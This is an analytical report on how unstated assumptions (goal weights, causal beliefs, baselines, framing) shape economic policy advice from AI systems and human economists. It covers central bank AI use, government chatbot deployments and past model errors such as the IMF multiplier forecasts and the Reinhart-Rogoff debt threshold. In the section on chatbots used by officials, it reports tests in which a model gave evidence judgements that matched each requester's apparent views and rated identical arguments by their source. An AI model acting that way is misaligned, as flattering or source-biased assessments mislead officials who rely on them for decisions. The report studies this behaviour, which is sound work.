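# Embedded assumptions in AI advice on economic policy, and the case for auditing them

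## How an adviser's assumptions decide its advice

Governments and central banks take economic advice from staff economists, outside experts and, increasingly, AI systems. Advisers give reasons for what they recommend, such as raising interest rates, cutting a tax or borrowing less, but they usually leave unstated some of the assumptions that drive the recommendation. These embedded assumptions include how much a lost job matters compared with a higher price, how a tax cut affects growth, and what state the economy is in today. Most of the AI systems that give this advice are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in words. Their advice depends on embedded assumptions as much as an economist's does.

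### Fiscal and monetary policy

Fiscal policy is how a government taxes, spends and borrows. Elected politicians decide it, typically through a budget that a finance minister proposes and a parliament votes on. Horton and El-Ganainy explain in *Fiscal Policy* that a government affects the economy directly through what it buys, and indirectly through taxes and transfers that change what households and firms spend.

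Monetary policy works mainly through a short-term interest rate. When that rate goes up, borrowing costs more, people buy fewer houses and cars, and firms invest less. The weaker demand slows the rise in prices but can also put people out of work. Many countries leave the decision to an independent central bank because politicians who control it may promise low inflation and then break the promise (Mathai 2021, *Monetary Policy*). In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee makes the decision.

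Five numbers recur in these decisions. Growth is the percentage rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services a country produces. Inflation is the yearly rise in a broad index of prices. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job. The labour force includes only people who are working or looking for work, so someone who gives up looking is no longer counted as unemployed. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. The debt ratio is government debt divided by a year's GDP, so it can rise in a recession even if the government borrows nothing new.

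### Four kinds of assumption

A goal weight is how much one outcome counts relative to another. A finance ministry that can either send cash to poor households or pay down debt has to decide, at least implicitly, how many points on the debt ratio a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient is worth. A central bank facing high inflation and rising unemployment has to weigh one against the other in the same way. Charles Evans, then president of the Chicago Fed, was unusually frank about his weights in a speech, *Monetary Goals and Strategy* (Evans 2014). He counted misses on the inflation and unemployment goals equally, and so treated the 9% unemployment of September 2011 as being as bad as 5½% inflation.

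Causal beliefs concern the direction and size of a policy's effects. The standard fiscal example is the multiplier, the change in national output that one extra unit of government spending brings about. With a multiplier of 1.5, a road programme costing 10 billion adds 15 billion to output; with 0.5 it adds 5 billion, and the case for it as a stimulus looks much weaker. The multiplier varies between economies. Horton and El-Ganainy note that it tends to be lower in small open economies, and can even turn negative where the spending makes people worry about the public finances. In monetary policy, the corresponding belief is how many jobs will be lost if interest rates rise by a given amount.

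Advice also needs a baseline, a picture of the present economy and its likely path. Suppose a tax cut is due to lapse next year. Extending it costs the treasury money if the baseline includes its expiry, but nothing if the baseline already includes its continuation. Central bankers rely on a less visible baseline, the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. In December 2025, Federal Reserve policymakers' estimates of the longer-run neutral rate ranged from 2.63% to 3.88%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Dual Mandate in Conflict* (2026). The actual rate after that meeting was about 3.63%, a full percentage point above neutral by the lowest estimate and slightly below it by the highest.

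Framing and omission are harder to identify, because every sentence in the memo can be true. For example, the St. Louis Fed analysis reports that US unemployment was 4.3% in January 2026, about its average for 2016–19, when the labour market looked strong. Yet the number of people on payrolls had barely changed since December 2024. A memo could make the labour market look either healthy or stalled by quoting only one of these figures. Similarly, a paper on closing a deficit might compare three spending cuts and never mention a tax rise.

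### A worked example

Economists often write a central bank's goals as a loss function, a formula that turns its misses into one number, which policymakers then try to keep as small as possible. Take an inflation target of 2% and a normal unemployment rate of 5%:

L = (inflation − 2)² + w(unemployment − 5)²

Here w is the goal weight on unemployment. If w is zero, only inflation matters. The higher w is, the more inflation the policymaker will accept to protect jobs. Economists usually write this weight as the Greek letter lambda, and Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, gave a speech about it called *Lambda* (Carney, 2017). He used output instead of unemployment, but the same logic applies.

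Suppose that holding interest rates leaves inflation at 3 percent and unemployment at 5 percent, for a loss of 1. Raising rates brings inflation down to 2 percent but pushes unemployment up to 6 percent, for a loss of w, the weight on unemployment. An adviser recommends raising rates if its w is below 1 and holding them if it is above 1. With equal weights of the kind Evans proposed, both options have the same loss.

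The advice can also change when the goals stay the same but the causal belief changes. If the adviser expects the rise to take unemployment to 7, the miss doubles, its square quadruples, and the loss is 4w. The advice then changes from raising to holding once w exceeds 0.25. Two advisers with the same data and the same values, including w = 0.5, will therefore disagree even though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. The one who expects unemployment of 6 compares a loss of 0.5 with 1 and recommends raising, while the one who expects 7 compares 2 with 1 and recommends holding.

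| What the adviser assumes | Loss if rates hold | Loss if rates rise | Advice is to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rise takes inflation from 3 to 2 and unemployment from 5 to 6 | 1 | w | if w is below 1 |
| The rise takes inflation from 3 to 2 and unemployment from 5 to 7 | 1 | 4w | if w is below 0.25 |
| Inflation is heading for 2.5 anyway; the rise takes it to 1.5 and unemployment from 5 to 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 + w | never, for any w above zero |
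| The economy is overheating; the rise takes inflation from 3 to 2 and unemployment from 4 to 5 | 1 + w | 0 | always |

The third row changes only the baseline, which is enough to rule out the rise. Advisers can easily disagree about the baseline. The St. Louis Fed put US inflation for 2025 at 2.9% and estimated that it might have been as low as 2.4% without new tariffs, so an adviser who expects the tariff effect to fade starts from a different baseline than one who does not.

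In the last row, the same policy serves both goals, so the weight doesn't affect the advice. Carney observed in 2017 that the United States and the euro area had seldom faced a real trade-off between inflation and output, even after the financial crisis. An adviser's goal weight can therefore go unnoticed for years and then decide its advice when the goals conflict. The Federal Reserve's goals were in conflict by early 2026, with inflation still above target and unemployment rising slowly.

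Central bank staff have run the same exercise on a full-sized economic model. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model*, took a loss function of this form, added a penalty for abrupt changes in the interest rate, and computed the best path for rates from late 2012, when they were near zero. With equal weights, the first rise came in early 2016. Giving unemployment ten times the weight delayed it by only nine months, because unemployment was so far from normal in 2012 that it dominated the loss even at equal weights. How much an assumption matters therefore depends on the situation. A newer version of the model, in which inflation responds less to slack in the economy, produced a slower climb in rates, while a baseline in which unemployment fell faster brought the first rise forward. Squaring the deviations is also an assumption, since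 it treats unemployment above and below its normal rate as equally harmful, and Brayton and colleagues point out that unemployment below that rate may do less harm.

A reader of the finished memo may see none of this. Advice to hold rates because raising them would raise unemployment too much could come from an adviser with w = 2 who expects unemployment of 6, or from one with w = 0.5 who expects 7. Both calculate a loss of 2 from raising rates. Good prose does not help the reader tell which adviser wrote the memo or whether its forecast makes sense. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) worry that a language model's policy answers can sound reasonable without being consistent with how economies behave. They put a model in charge of policy in simulated economies and score its actions by what happens next.

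### Assumptions and mandates

An adviser cannot leave values out when it ranks two options with different mixes of inflation and unemployment, because the ranking depends on w, the weight given to unemployment relative to inflation. Dropping unemployment from the formula sets w to zero, and treating the goals "equally" sets it to one. An adviser that only lists options, without recommending any, still has to choose which ones to list and forecast what each would do.

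Human committees' decisions also depend on their members' assumptions. At the Federal Reserve's December 2025 meeting, seven of its 19 policymakers would have set a different rate from the one the committee chose, six of them higher and one lower, though all shared the 2% inflation target. So it isn't wrong for an AI adviser to have assumptions, but a government needs to know what they are and whether they match the mandate of the institution that takes the advice.

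Some mandates leave less open than others. In Britain, Carney said, "Society chooses the ends", and the Bank of England's committee chooses the means within limits. The government sets a 2% inflation target and gives it priority, but asks the committee to explain any short-run trade-off with output and jobs. If an adviser to the Bank put employment first, it would be overruling an elected government. The American mandate leaves more open. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) sets a 2% inflation target but no number for employment. It commits the Fed to "a balanced approach" when the two goals conflict, but gives no value for w. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Interpret and Pursue the Dual Mandate?* (2026), the economist Fernando Martin says that deciding whether the labour market is at maximum employment is "a judgment call at the end of the day".

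For an adviser to the Federal Reserve, matching the mandate can only mean keeping its weights within a range. A weight of zero is clearly outside that range, but many positive weights are defensible. Fiscal policy leaves even more room, since how to weigh inequality against debt is a large part of what elections are about. Where the mandate leaves room, officials who answer to the public are supposed to choose the weight. If a model uses its own weight and nobody notices, those officials have unintentionally given up that choice.

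### Where a model's assumptions come from

A model's assumptions come from the text it is trained on, the later training that shapes its answers, and whatever the institution deploying it adds.

In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. If that text treats public debt as a danger more often than as a tool, the model's answers will tend to do so too. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that politically engaged documents make up about 5.4% of the pre-training collections it examined, and that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by roughly three to one across the training sets. These counts are suggestive, but they don't show how any of the documents changes the weight a model gives to a goal.

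Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that early leanings persist in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They studied reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during later training, built on two families of base model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The same developer had trained a Gemma-based reward model and a Llama-based one on the same human preferences. When the two scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The researchers traced this difference to the base models.

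Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant through post-training. They usually train it first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then to produce answers that people or a reward model prefer. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked a model's stance on contested topics through both steps. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on a different set of examples left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. Preference training afterwards had little effect on the model's stance, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express nearly the same values.

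Training can also exaggerate a leaning in the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven proportions from 0 to 100%. On the questions that the training covered, all five of their training methods produced models that were more lopsided than the data. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the effect. Neither experiment is about economic policy, and both used small open models, so they show how a leaning can arise but are weak evidence of how large it would be in a system that a treasury would buy.

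The deploying institution adds the last set of assumptions. It writes standing instructions, may assign a role ("you advise the central bank"), and supplies documents such as its own forecasts. If those documents contain only one estimate of the fiscal multiplier, they supply a causal belief. Wording also matters. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) found in *Large Language Models* that switching the model or rephrasing the prompt could change the size and even the sign of a statistical result in applications to finance and politics. Roles affect values too. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) measured how much weight the model gave to different goals and found that it gave more to inflation when it played a central bank governor.

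Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that how far instructions can override a model's training depends on the model's history. One of their interventions at the time of use flipped 58% of answers in models that had been politically neutral through both stages of training, but only 2% in models that had leaned Republican through both.

A finance ministry can read the instructions it gives a model, but it usually cannot inspect the other sources of the model's assumptions, because developers of commercial models often keep their training data secret. Nor can it infer the assumptions from a single recommendation, which, as the worked example showed, is compatible with quite different ones. It therefore has to test how the model responds to different questions. Choice experiments isolate the weights a model gives to different goals by stating a policy's outcomes and varying them. Causal tests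 cover only what the model thinks a policy does. Comparisons with professional economists provide a benchmark for both, and forecasts and simulated rate committees also involve the model's baseline. Evidence on whether these assumptions matter in practice comes from records of where governments already use these systems, the history of economic models that carried wrong assumptions into policy, and experiments on people who receive slanted advice.

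## Where governments and central banks already use AI for economic advice

Central banks and finance ministries mostly use AI to process data, make forecasts and draft text, rather than to advise directly on decisions. A few governments have begun to use it more directly. Russia's finance ministry is testing it on spending requests, and the United Arab Emirates has announced an AI adviser to its cabinet. This difference matters because staff have several chances to catch a bad assumption in a data tool before it reaches a minister, whereas a recommendation may go straight to the person who decides.

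### What central banks report about themselves

The Irving Fisher Committee, a forum on central bank statistics hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, surveys its members on AI. The committee's chair, Alberto Naudon, presented a survey from September and October 2024 that covered 60 jurisdictions in *IFC survey on central banks’ use of AI and ML* (2025). The BIS's *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (2025) describes members as quickly adopting new data science techniques, including in economic research and statistics.

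The committee returned to the subject in October 2026 with a report by Juan Pablo Cova, *AI readiness in central banks* (2026). According to *Banki centralne stawiają na AI* (2026), an article in the Polish magazine CEO Magazyn Polska, the report found that central banks expect AI to have its largest impact in cybersecurity and far less in monetary policy. The ranking covers expectations rather than current use. A central bank could expect AI to change little about how it sets interest rates while its economists already use a chatbot to draft the notes that the rate-setters read.

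In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments at central banks rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023.

A 2025 survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum (OMFIF), a think tank, found more reluctance to use AI. More than 60% of central bank respondents said AI did not yet support their core operations, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*, and those that used it did so mostly to summarise data or scan markets. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) adds that the banks keep AI away from decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences. NDTV reported that a working group of ten central banks contributed to the findings, and that the heaviest users among them were the most cautious. But OMFIF surveyed central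 banks as investors, so its results are a better guide to how they manage their reserves than to how they set interest rates.

The results of surveys like these also depend on which institutions respond. SEACEN (2026), a centre for Southeast Asian central banks, received responses to its own survey from 13 of its 19 full members. Even institutions that respond can report only the uses they know about.

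### Data work and forecasting

*AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026) describes in some detail how the European Central Bank (ECB) uses AI. Philip Lane sits on the ECB's Executive Board, so this is the bank's own account. ECB staff search newspapers for signals such as how much attention people are paying to inflation, and they use machine learning to forecast.

The forecasting tool that the ECB has documented best is a quantile regression forest, not an LLM. It builds many decision trees from past data, each of which sorts past periods by simple tests, such as whether wage growth was above some threshold. To forecast inflation, it runs the latest figures through every tree, finds the past periods sorted into the same group, and collects the inflation rates that followed them. This produces a range of possible outcomes with a probability for each, rather than the single number an ordinary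 forecast gives.

*Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ECB uses the forest model. The model draws on 60 indicators, and staff have used it to help prepare monetary policy since the end of 2022. They compare its forecast range with the official inflation projection. If the projection is near the bottom of the range, inflation is more likely to come in above the projection. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the range was mostly or entirely above the projection for core inflation, which excludes energy and food. Core inflation then came in 0.2 percentage points above that projection.

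A forest of this kind has an embedded assumption in its baseline, since it can only compare the present with episodes in its training data. If firms start passing on wage costs in a way they never have before, it has no similar episode to use. Economists can at least see this limitation, because they know which indicators the forest uses and can split a forecast into the contribution of each one. Arce and colleagues suggest that such methods may reduce the need for expert judgement. Relying less on judgement would remove one source of unstated assumptions, but it would also make the bank more dependent on the present resembling the past.

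The BIS has a forecaster that applies the machinery of LLMs to economic time series instead of text. *Introducing BISTRO* (2026) explains that an economist can ask it for a baseline forecast of inflation, then feed in an assumed path for another variable, such as oil prices, and see how the forecast changes. The economist chooses the oil price path and can write it down, but the forecaster has learned from data how strongly inflation responds to oil. That learned response is a causal assumption, or at least works like one.

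Russia's finance ministry plans to use AI models to help forecast federal revenue, according to a policy document for 2027–2029 that Vedomosti reported on in *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026). A revenue forecast largely determines how much a government can plan to spend without borrowing more, so an optimistic assumption about growth would loosen the budget even if no one had argued for looser policy.

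### Drafting and analysis

LLMs are used mainly for working with text. Lane reports that AI tools at the ECB help prepare briefings and summaries, all of which experts review before use. One tool drafts a summary of each transcript from the bank's interviews with companies and proposes numerical scores. This has cut the time for a write-up from about an hour to 20–30 minutes, and Lane says quality has not suffered.

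The main risk here is omission. If the draft leaves out a manager's remark about planned layoffs, a reviewer will notice only by checking the transcript. Presumably, people used to spend some of the half-hour saved on that transcript.

Lane wants the ECB to use AI to scan and summarise economic indicators, market developments and news before meetings of the Governing Council, which sets euro area interest rates. Over 2026 and 2027, the bank plans to move from experiments to systematic use, with a workbench on which staff can build their own assistants. It eventually aims to use AI in most of its processes. At the Bank of Italy, Giuseppe Bruno has explored agentic AI (language models that carry out several steps and call other software on their own) for economic policy briefings.

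The BIS published a more specialised assistant in November 2026. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) describes a set of plain-text files that a standard AI coding agent reads before it does econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data. The files contain workflows, a verified dictionary of standard specifications for economic models, and a tested reference library. This design probably makes some assumptions easier to find. If an economist asks a bare chatbot to estimate what a rate rise does to jobs, the chatbot selects the equations, whereas with a dictionary someone has chosen them in advance and another economist can read the file and object. The choice still matters, and an institution that relies on one dictionary will tend to make the same choice everywhere.

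Federal Reserve staff have used LLMs as research instruments. Dunn, Meade and colleagues (2024), in *Using Generative AI Models to Understand FOMC Monetary Policy Discussions*, tested whether off-the-shelf models could identify the topics of the Fed's past deliberations. Vilán (2026), in *Assessing Monetary Policy Globally*, uses LLMs and economic models to assess monetary policy around the world. The second task leaves more room for embedded assumptions than identifying topics, which is mostly a matter of reading, because judging whether a country's interest rate is too high requires some view of its neutral rate and of how its central bank should weigh inflation against jobs. Both notes are staff research, and neither is evidence that an LLM's assessment reached the committee that sets US rates.

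### Reviewing requests and advising the cabinet

Among finance ministries, Russia's comes closest to having AI make recommendations, in its pilots on spending. *От тестов к практике* ("From tests to practice"; Anastasia Golubnichaya, 2026) describes the pilots based on information from Olga Borisova of the Financial University under the Russian government. The university is working with the ministry on the revenue forecasts. In one pilot, an AI agent does the first check of ministries' applications to set up spending items and passes unusual cases to a specialist. In another, AI checks requests for extra money for measures that duplicate each other, compares proposals with existing programmes, and examines their history.

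The ministry plans to integrate AI fully into its main work by the next budget cycle, and to extend similar projects to the tax service, the treasury and customs. Officials are also drafting rules on who is responsible for decisions made with AI.

Checking for duplicates involves judgement. A wage subsidy for young workers and a training grant for the same people overlap if both are meant to increase employment, but not if the grant is meant to build skills. When an agent flags the grant as a duplicate, the result depends on an assumption about the grant's purpose, and the ministry that requested the money then has to argue against a finding that looks technical. The definition of an unusual case also matters, because only unusual cases are certain to be decided by a specialist.

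The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, at least in its announced plans. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council, and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, the system would support decision-making, analyse the councils' decisions in real time, give technical advice and make policies more efficient.

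Little is known beyond these stated tasks. The announcement does not identify the underlying model or its developer, the data it receives, or the instructions it works under. Nor does it say whether ministers get the advice in writing or whether anyone records what they do with it. In April 2026 the government renamed one of the bodies that the system was to advise. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* says the renamed body, the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, will review policies and legislation and make recommendations to the cabinet. It also sets a target of moving half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, but does not mention the advisory member or anything it had done in its first months.

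The phrase "more efficient" hides a judgment about how much each goal matters. Cutting a fuel subsidy is efficient if the aim is to save money or reduce waste, but much less obviously so if the aim is to protect poor households. Outsiders cannot tell which aim the Emirati system gives more weight to, or whether anyone instructed it to do so.

### Chatbots on officials' desks

Formal deployments may matter less than the general-purpose chatbots that officials use on their own. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in automated systems, studied that use in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* The study combines public registers, freedom-of-information requests and some small experiments, and AlgorithmWatch calls it preliminary.

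All three governments use chatbots that can research and summarise for officials. The Swiss GovGPT runs on Meta's Llama, and Britain's Redbox passed questions to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These arrangements change fast. In the summer of 2025 Redbox had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week, but by October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. Anyone who had measured Redbox's assumptions that summer would have had to repeat the work on another product.

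In one of AlgorithmWatch's examples, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, described trying an AI tool on the "active pension", a tax break for people who work past retirement age. He was astonished at what it offered, including specific wording. Merz did not name the tool, and it is not known whether any of its wording or ideas were used in the bill.

AlgorithmWatch also tested prompts of the sort it expected officials to write. In one, a policy analyst asked a model to answer two emails about AI regulation and judge which side the evidence favoured. The model told a centre-left politician's office that the evidence better supported strong regulation, and told Merz's office that it better supported caution, with medium confidence both times. AlgorithmWatch attributes the difference to the change of politician. But the emails also expressed different worries, one about market concentration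 and the other about compliance costs, so the model may have been agreeing with the views in each email more than with the party. Either explanation is a problem for a finance minister, because a model may present the evidence as supporting a worry about debt just because the minister mentioned it.

Another test kept the argument the same and changed only its source. A model rated a case for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a Swiss economic institute, and at 0.58 when it attributed the same words to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. The model called it implausible that the foundation would argue this. In other answers, arguments for fiscal restraint got lower ratings because they came from Germany's Social Democrats. Many people would instead give extra credit to an argument that had persuaded a natural opponent. These are a few examples from small tests,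 and AlgorithmWatch notes that similar changes often made no difference. They show that changing the source can affect a model's rating, but not how often it does.

### The tariff formula of April 2025

The best-known allegation that a chatbot shaped economic policy concerns the "reciprocal" tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out that the rates came from a simple ratio, then found that several chatbots gave much the same method when asked how to "solve" trade deficits, with warnings that it was crude and risky. AlgorithmWatch describes this as a possible but "admittedly unprovable" case of chatbot influence.

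The official account has no chatbot in it. The Office of the United States Trade Representative published the formula and presented it as the tariff that would bring the trade deficit with each country to zero:

tariff = (imports − exports) / (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε is how strongly imports fall when their price rises, and φ is how much of a tariff ends up in import prices. The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports. If a country sells the United States $20 billion of goods and buys $10 billion of US goods, the deficit is $10 billion, or half of imports, and the formula gives 50%. The administration then roughly halved the results and set a minimum of 10%, so this country's tariff would be 25%.

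The formula does resemble the chatbots' answers, but that is weak evidence that it came from a chatbot. Anyone who wants a tariff that grows with a bilateral deficit, and has only trade figures, will quickly arrive at something like this ratio. Chatbots learn from what people have written, so a person and a chatbot can easily arrive at it separately. The question observers asked the chatbots also already contained the most contestable idea, that a deficit with a single country is a problem for tariffs to solve. To show that a chatbot was the source, someone would have to produce a prompt, a draft or a witness from inside the administration, and nobody has.

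Whoever wrote it, the formula contains an embedded assumption about how much of a tariff is passed on to import prices. If the whole tariff were passed on, φ would be 1 and the same country's rate before halving would be 12.5%, a quarter of the published method's result. A reader who saw only the final table of tariffs would not have known that the rates depended on this assumption.

### Tracing advice to a decision

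There is no documented case of an embedded assumption in an LLM changing a fiscal or monetary decision. The ECB's forest model is the clearest example of AI output being used in preparing rate decisions, but it is not an LLM, and its output is considered alongside other forecasts and staff judgement. Nobody has shown that the Governing Council would have set a different rate without it.

The lack of a case is only mildly reassuring, because the records that could reveal one are mostly unavailable. An investigator would need to know the prompt, the answer, roughly what the official would have advised otherwise, and how the answer fed into the final decision. Governments rarely release even the prompt. *New Scientist* used a freedom-of-information request to obtain seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including one on why small businesses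 were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he used chatbots, often for one or two hours a day, to structure his thoughts and get extra ideas. When AlgorithmWatch asked the ministry for his prompts, it replied that Wildberger had not used AI chatbots as minister. Both statements can be true if the ministry does not count thinking about policy as official use, but then the use most relevant to this report leaves no official record.

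Even complete logs from one office might not reveal an assumption that several offices share. If a treasury, a central bank and a prime minister's staff all consult the same model about the same tax cut, they may all get similar estimates of its effect on growth. A minister who receives all three estimates will reasonably take them for agreement among three sets of economists.

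## What happened when economic models carried wrong assumptions

Economists have reconstructed several cases in which a wrong assumption inside a technical tool entered a policy debate. Three especially well-documented cases concern how budget cuts affect output, how much government debt is too much, and how much spare capacity the US economy had in the 1970s.

### Budget cuts in Europe after 2010

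In early 2010 many European governments announced plans to cut spending or raise taxes over several years. Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the ECB, dismissed the idea that austerity threatened growth and jobs. Other economists expected austerity to do unusually heavy damage. Central banks had little room to offset it because they had already cut interest rates almost to zero, and many households and firms could not borrow to get through a bad year.

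Two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty and publishes forecasts for most of the world, tested the question on the fund's own record. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, reasoned that if forecasters had the multiplier right, their errors should have nothing to do with the size of the planned cuts. If they had set it too low, growth should have disappointed most where governments planned to cut most. Using the April 2010 forecasts for 26 European economies, they estimated this equation:

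growth forecast error, 2010–11 = α + β × planned consolidation, 2010–11 + ε

The error is actual growth over the two years minus forecast growth. Consolidation is the planned improvement in the budget balance as a percentage of GDP, excluding the effects of the business cycle and one-off items. α is the constant, and ε is the part of the error the equation leaves unexplained. If the forecasts had used accurate multipliers, β would be zero. The estimated β was −1.095, so each extra 1% of GDP in planned consolidation was associated with output about 1.1% lower than forecast.

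The regression measures only the gap between the true multiplier and the one forecasters assumed, which they had not written down. Blanchard and Leigh inferred that the assumed multiplier was about 0.5, the average in the IMF's studies of earlier decades. Adding the gap of about 1.1 gives an actual multiplier of about 1.6. For a cut of 3% of GDP, a forecaster using 0.5 would expect to lose 1.5% of output, while a multiplier of 1.6 implies a loss of 4.8%. A similar regression for unemployment implies that the same cut would leave the rate about 1.8 percentage points higher than forecast.

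An error of that size can reverse the case for a cut. Suppose a country with GDP and debt of 100 each borrows 3 less than it otherwise would. If output falls by 1.5%, the debt ratio drops to about 98.5%. If output falls by 4.8%, the ratio rises to about 102%, even before counting lost tax revenue.

The finding drew objections from the institutions whose forecasts and policies it called into question. According to the Dutch forecasting agency CPB, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, suggested that the result depended on including Greece. Greece affects the size of the estimate. Without Greece and Germany, which had the largest planned changes, β shrinks to −0.776 but remains statistically significant.

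Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for economics, wrote to finance ministers in February 2013 that the debate on multipliers "has not been helpful" and risked eroding confidence. He argued that governments had cut more than they planned, which would make each planned cut look more harmful than it was. The economist Karl Whelan correctly replied in *Olli's Follies* that IMF economists had already checked this. They found that actual cuts matched planned ones closely enough to leave the result almost unchanged.

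Rehn also objected that many countries were still running temporary stimulus in 2010, and that lasting cuts do less harm. Whelan, whose doctoral supervisor was Blanchard, overstated the evidence when he answered that the relationship was also strong in 2011 and 2012. For forecasts made in 2011, β was −0.467 and not statistically significant, and for those made in 2012 it was −0.357. Blanchard and Leigh thought that forecasters might have been learning, or that multipliers might have fallen.

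The IMF result shows that governments were choosing between options whose costs the main forecasters had understated. As Blanchard and Leigh stressed, it does not show that governments should have avoided cuts, since the short-run cost is only one consideration. NIESR (2013), a British research institute that opposed the Commission's policies, accepted that the result did not by itself prove the Commission wrong.

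### The 90% debt threshold

The second case is a table of averages in *Growth in a Time of Debt* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010). The paper sorted annual data for 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 into four groups by ratio of public debt to GDP and compared their growth. Growth averaged roughly 3 to 4% a year in the three groups below 90%, but the published average for the group above 90% was −0.1%. That group's median, which extreme values affect less, was 1.6%, compared with about 3% in the two groups just below it.

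Politicians soon took up the threshold. Shortly before he became Britain's finance minister, George Osborne cited the work as showing that a debt trap became an imminent risk at 90%, according to Central Banking's *High debt heralds new rate policy*. In the United States, Republican congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan called the work "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% had a significant negative effect on growth. The House of Representatives passed the plan, which cited no other evidence on the point.

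Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried repeatedly to reproduce the results and failed. His professors assumed at first that the mistake was his, as World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) recounts. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their historical data online, but without the exact series, years and methods behind the paper. In April 2013 they sent him the working spreadsheet. With it, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could rebuild the −0.1% from these figures:

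| Country | Years counted above 90% | Average growth in those years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 19 | 2.9 |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4 |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0 |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7 |
| New Zealand | 1 | −7.9 |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4 |
| United States | 4 | −2.0 |

The average of the seven growth rates is −0.1%. A formula that stopped five rows short had dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, and Belgium had 25 years above the threshold. The calculation also left out the first postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Because it weighted countries equally, New Zealand's single year above the threshold, a terrible one, counted as much as Britain's 19. Herndon and colleagues restored the missing data, weighted every year equally, and got an average of 2.2%.

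The famous spreadsheet error had little effect by itself, lowering the average from 2.2% to 1.9%. Leaving out the early years also gives 1.9% on its own, as does weighting by country. Together, those two choices lower the average to 0.3%, because New Zealand is left with a single year and weighting by country gives that year an eighth of the total weight.

In their reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), the two economists admitted the spreadsheet error and rejected the other charges. They noted that they had also left out Spain's fast-growing, low-debt 1960s while they sorted out conflicting sources, and that including those years would have strengthened their result. They had always stressed the median in public, and their fuller 2012 study had put average growth at 2.3% when debt was above the threshold. Their weighting is also defensible, since Herndon and colleagues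 acknowledge that 19 consecutive years in one country may not carry 19 times the information of one year.

The corrected figures in Reinhart and Rogoff's *Errata* (2013) still depend heavily on the choice of historical series for New Zealand. For debt above 90% of GDP, average growth is 2.0% with one series and 1.0% with the other, and median growth is 2.5% and 1.9% respectively. Median growth for debt between 60 and 90% is 2.9%, so the original claim of a one-point gap holds with the second series, but the gap shrinks to 0.4 points with the first.

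The evidence for a 90% threshold is weaker than the evidence for a link between debt and growth. Reinhart and Rogoff took the 90% boundary from earlier literature and policy discussion, and they wrote in 2010 that nothing sudden happens between 89% and 91%. When Herndon and colleagues split the top group, average growth fell gradually, from 3.2% for debt of 60–90% to 2.4% for 90–120% and 1.6% above that. Such averages also cannot establish whether debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt, but Ryan's budget plan treated slower growth as an effect of debt. He and Osborne might have wanted lower deficits anyway, but the 90% figure made a contested causal belief look like a measurement.

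### Slack in the American economy

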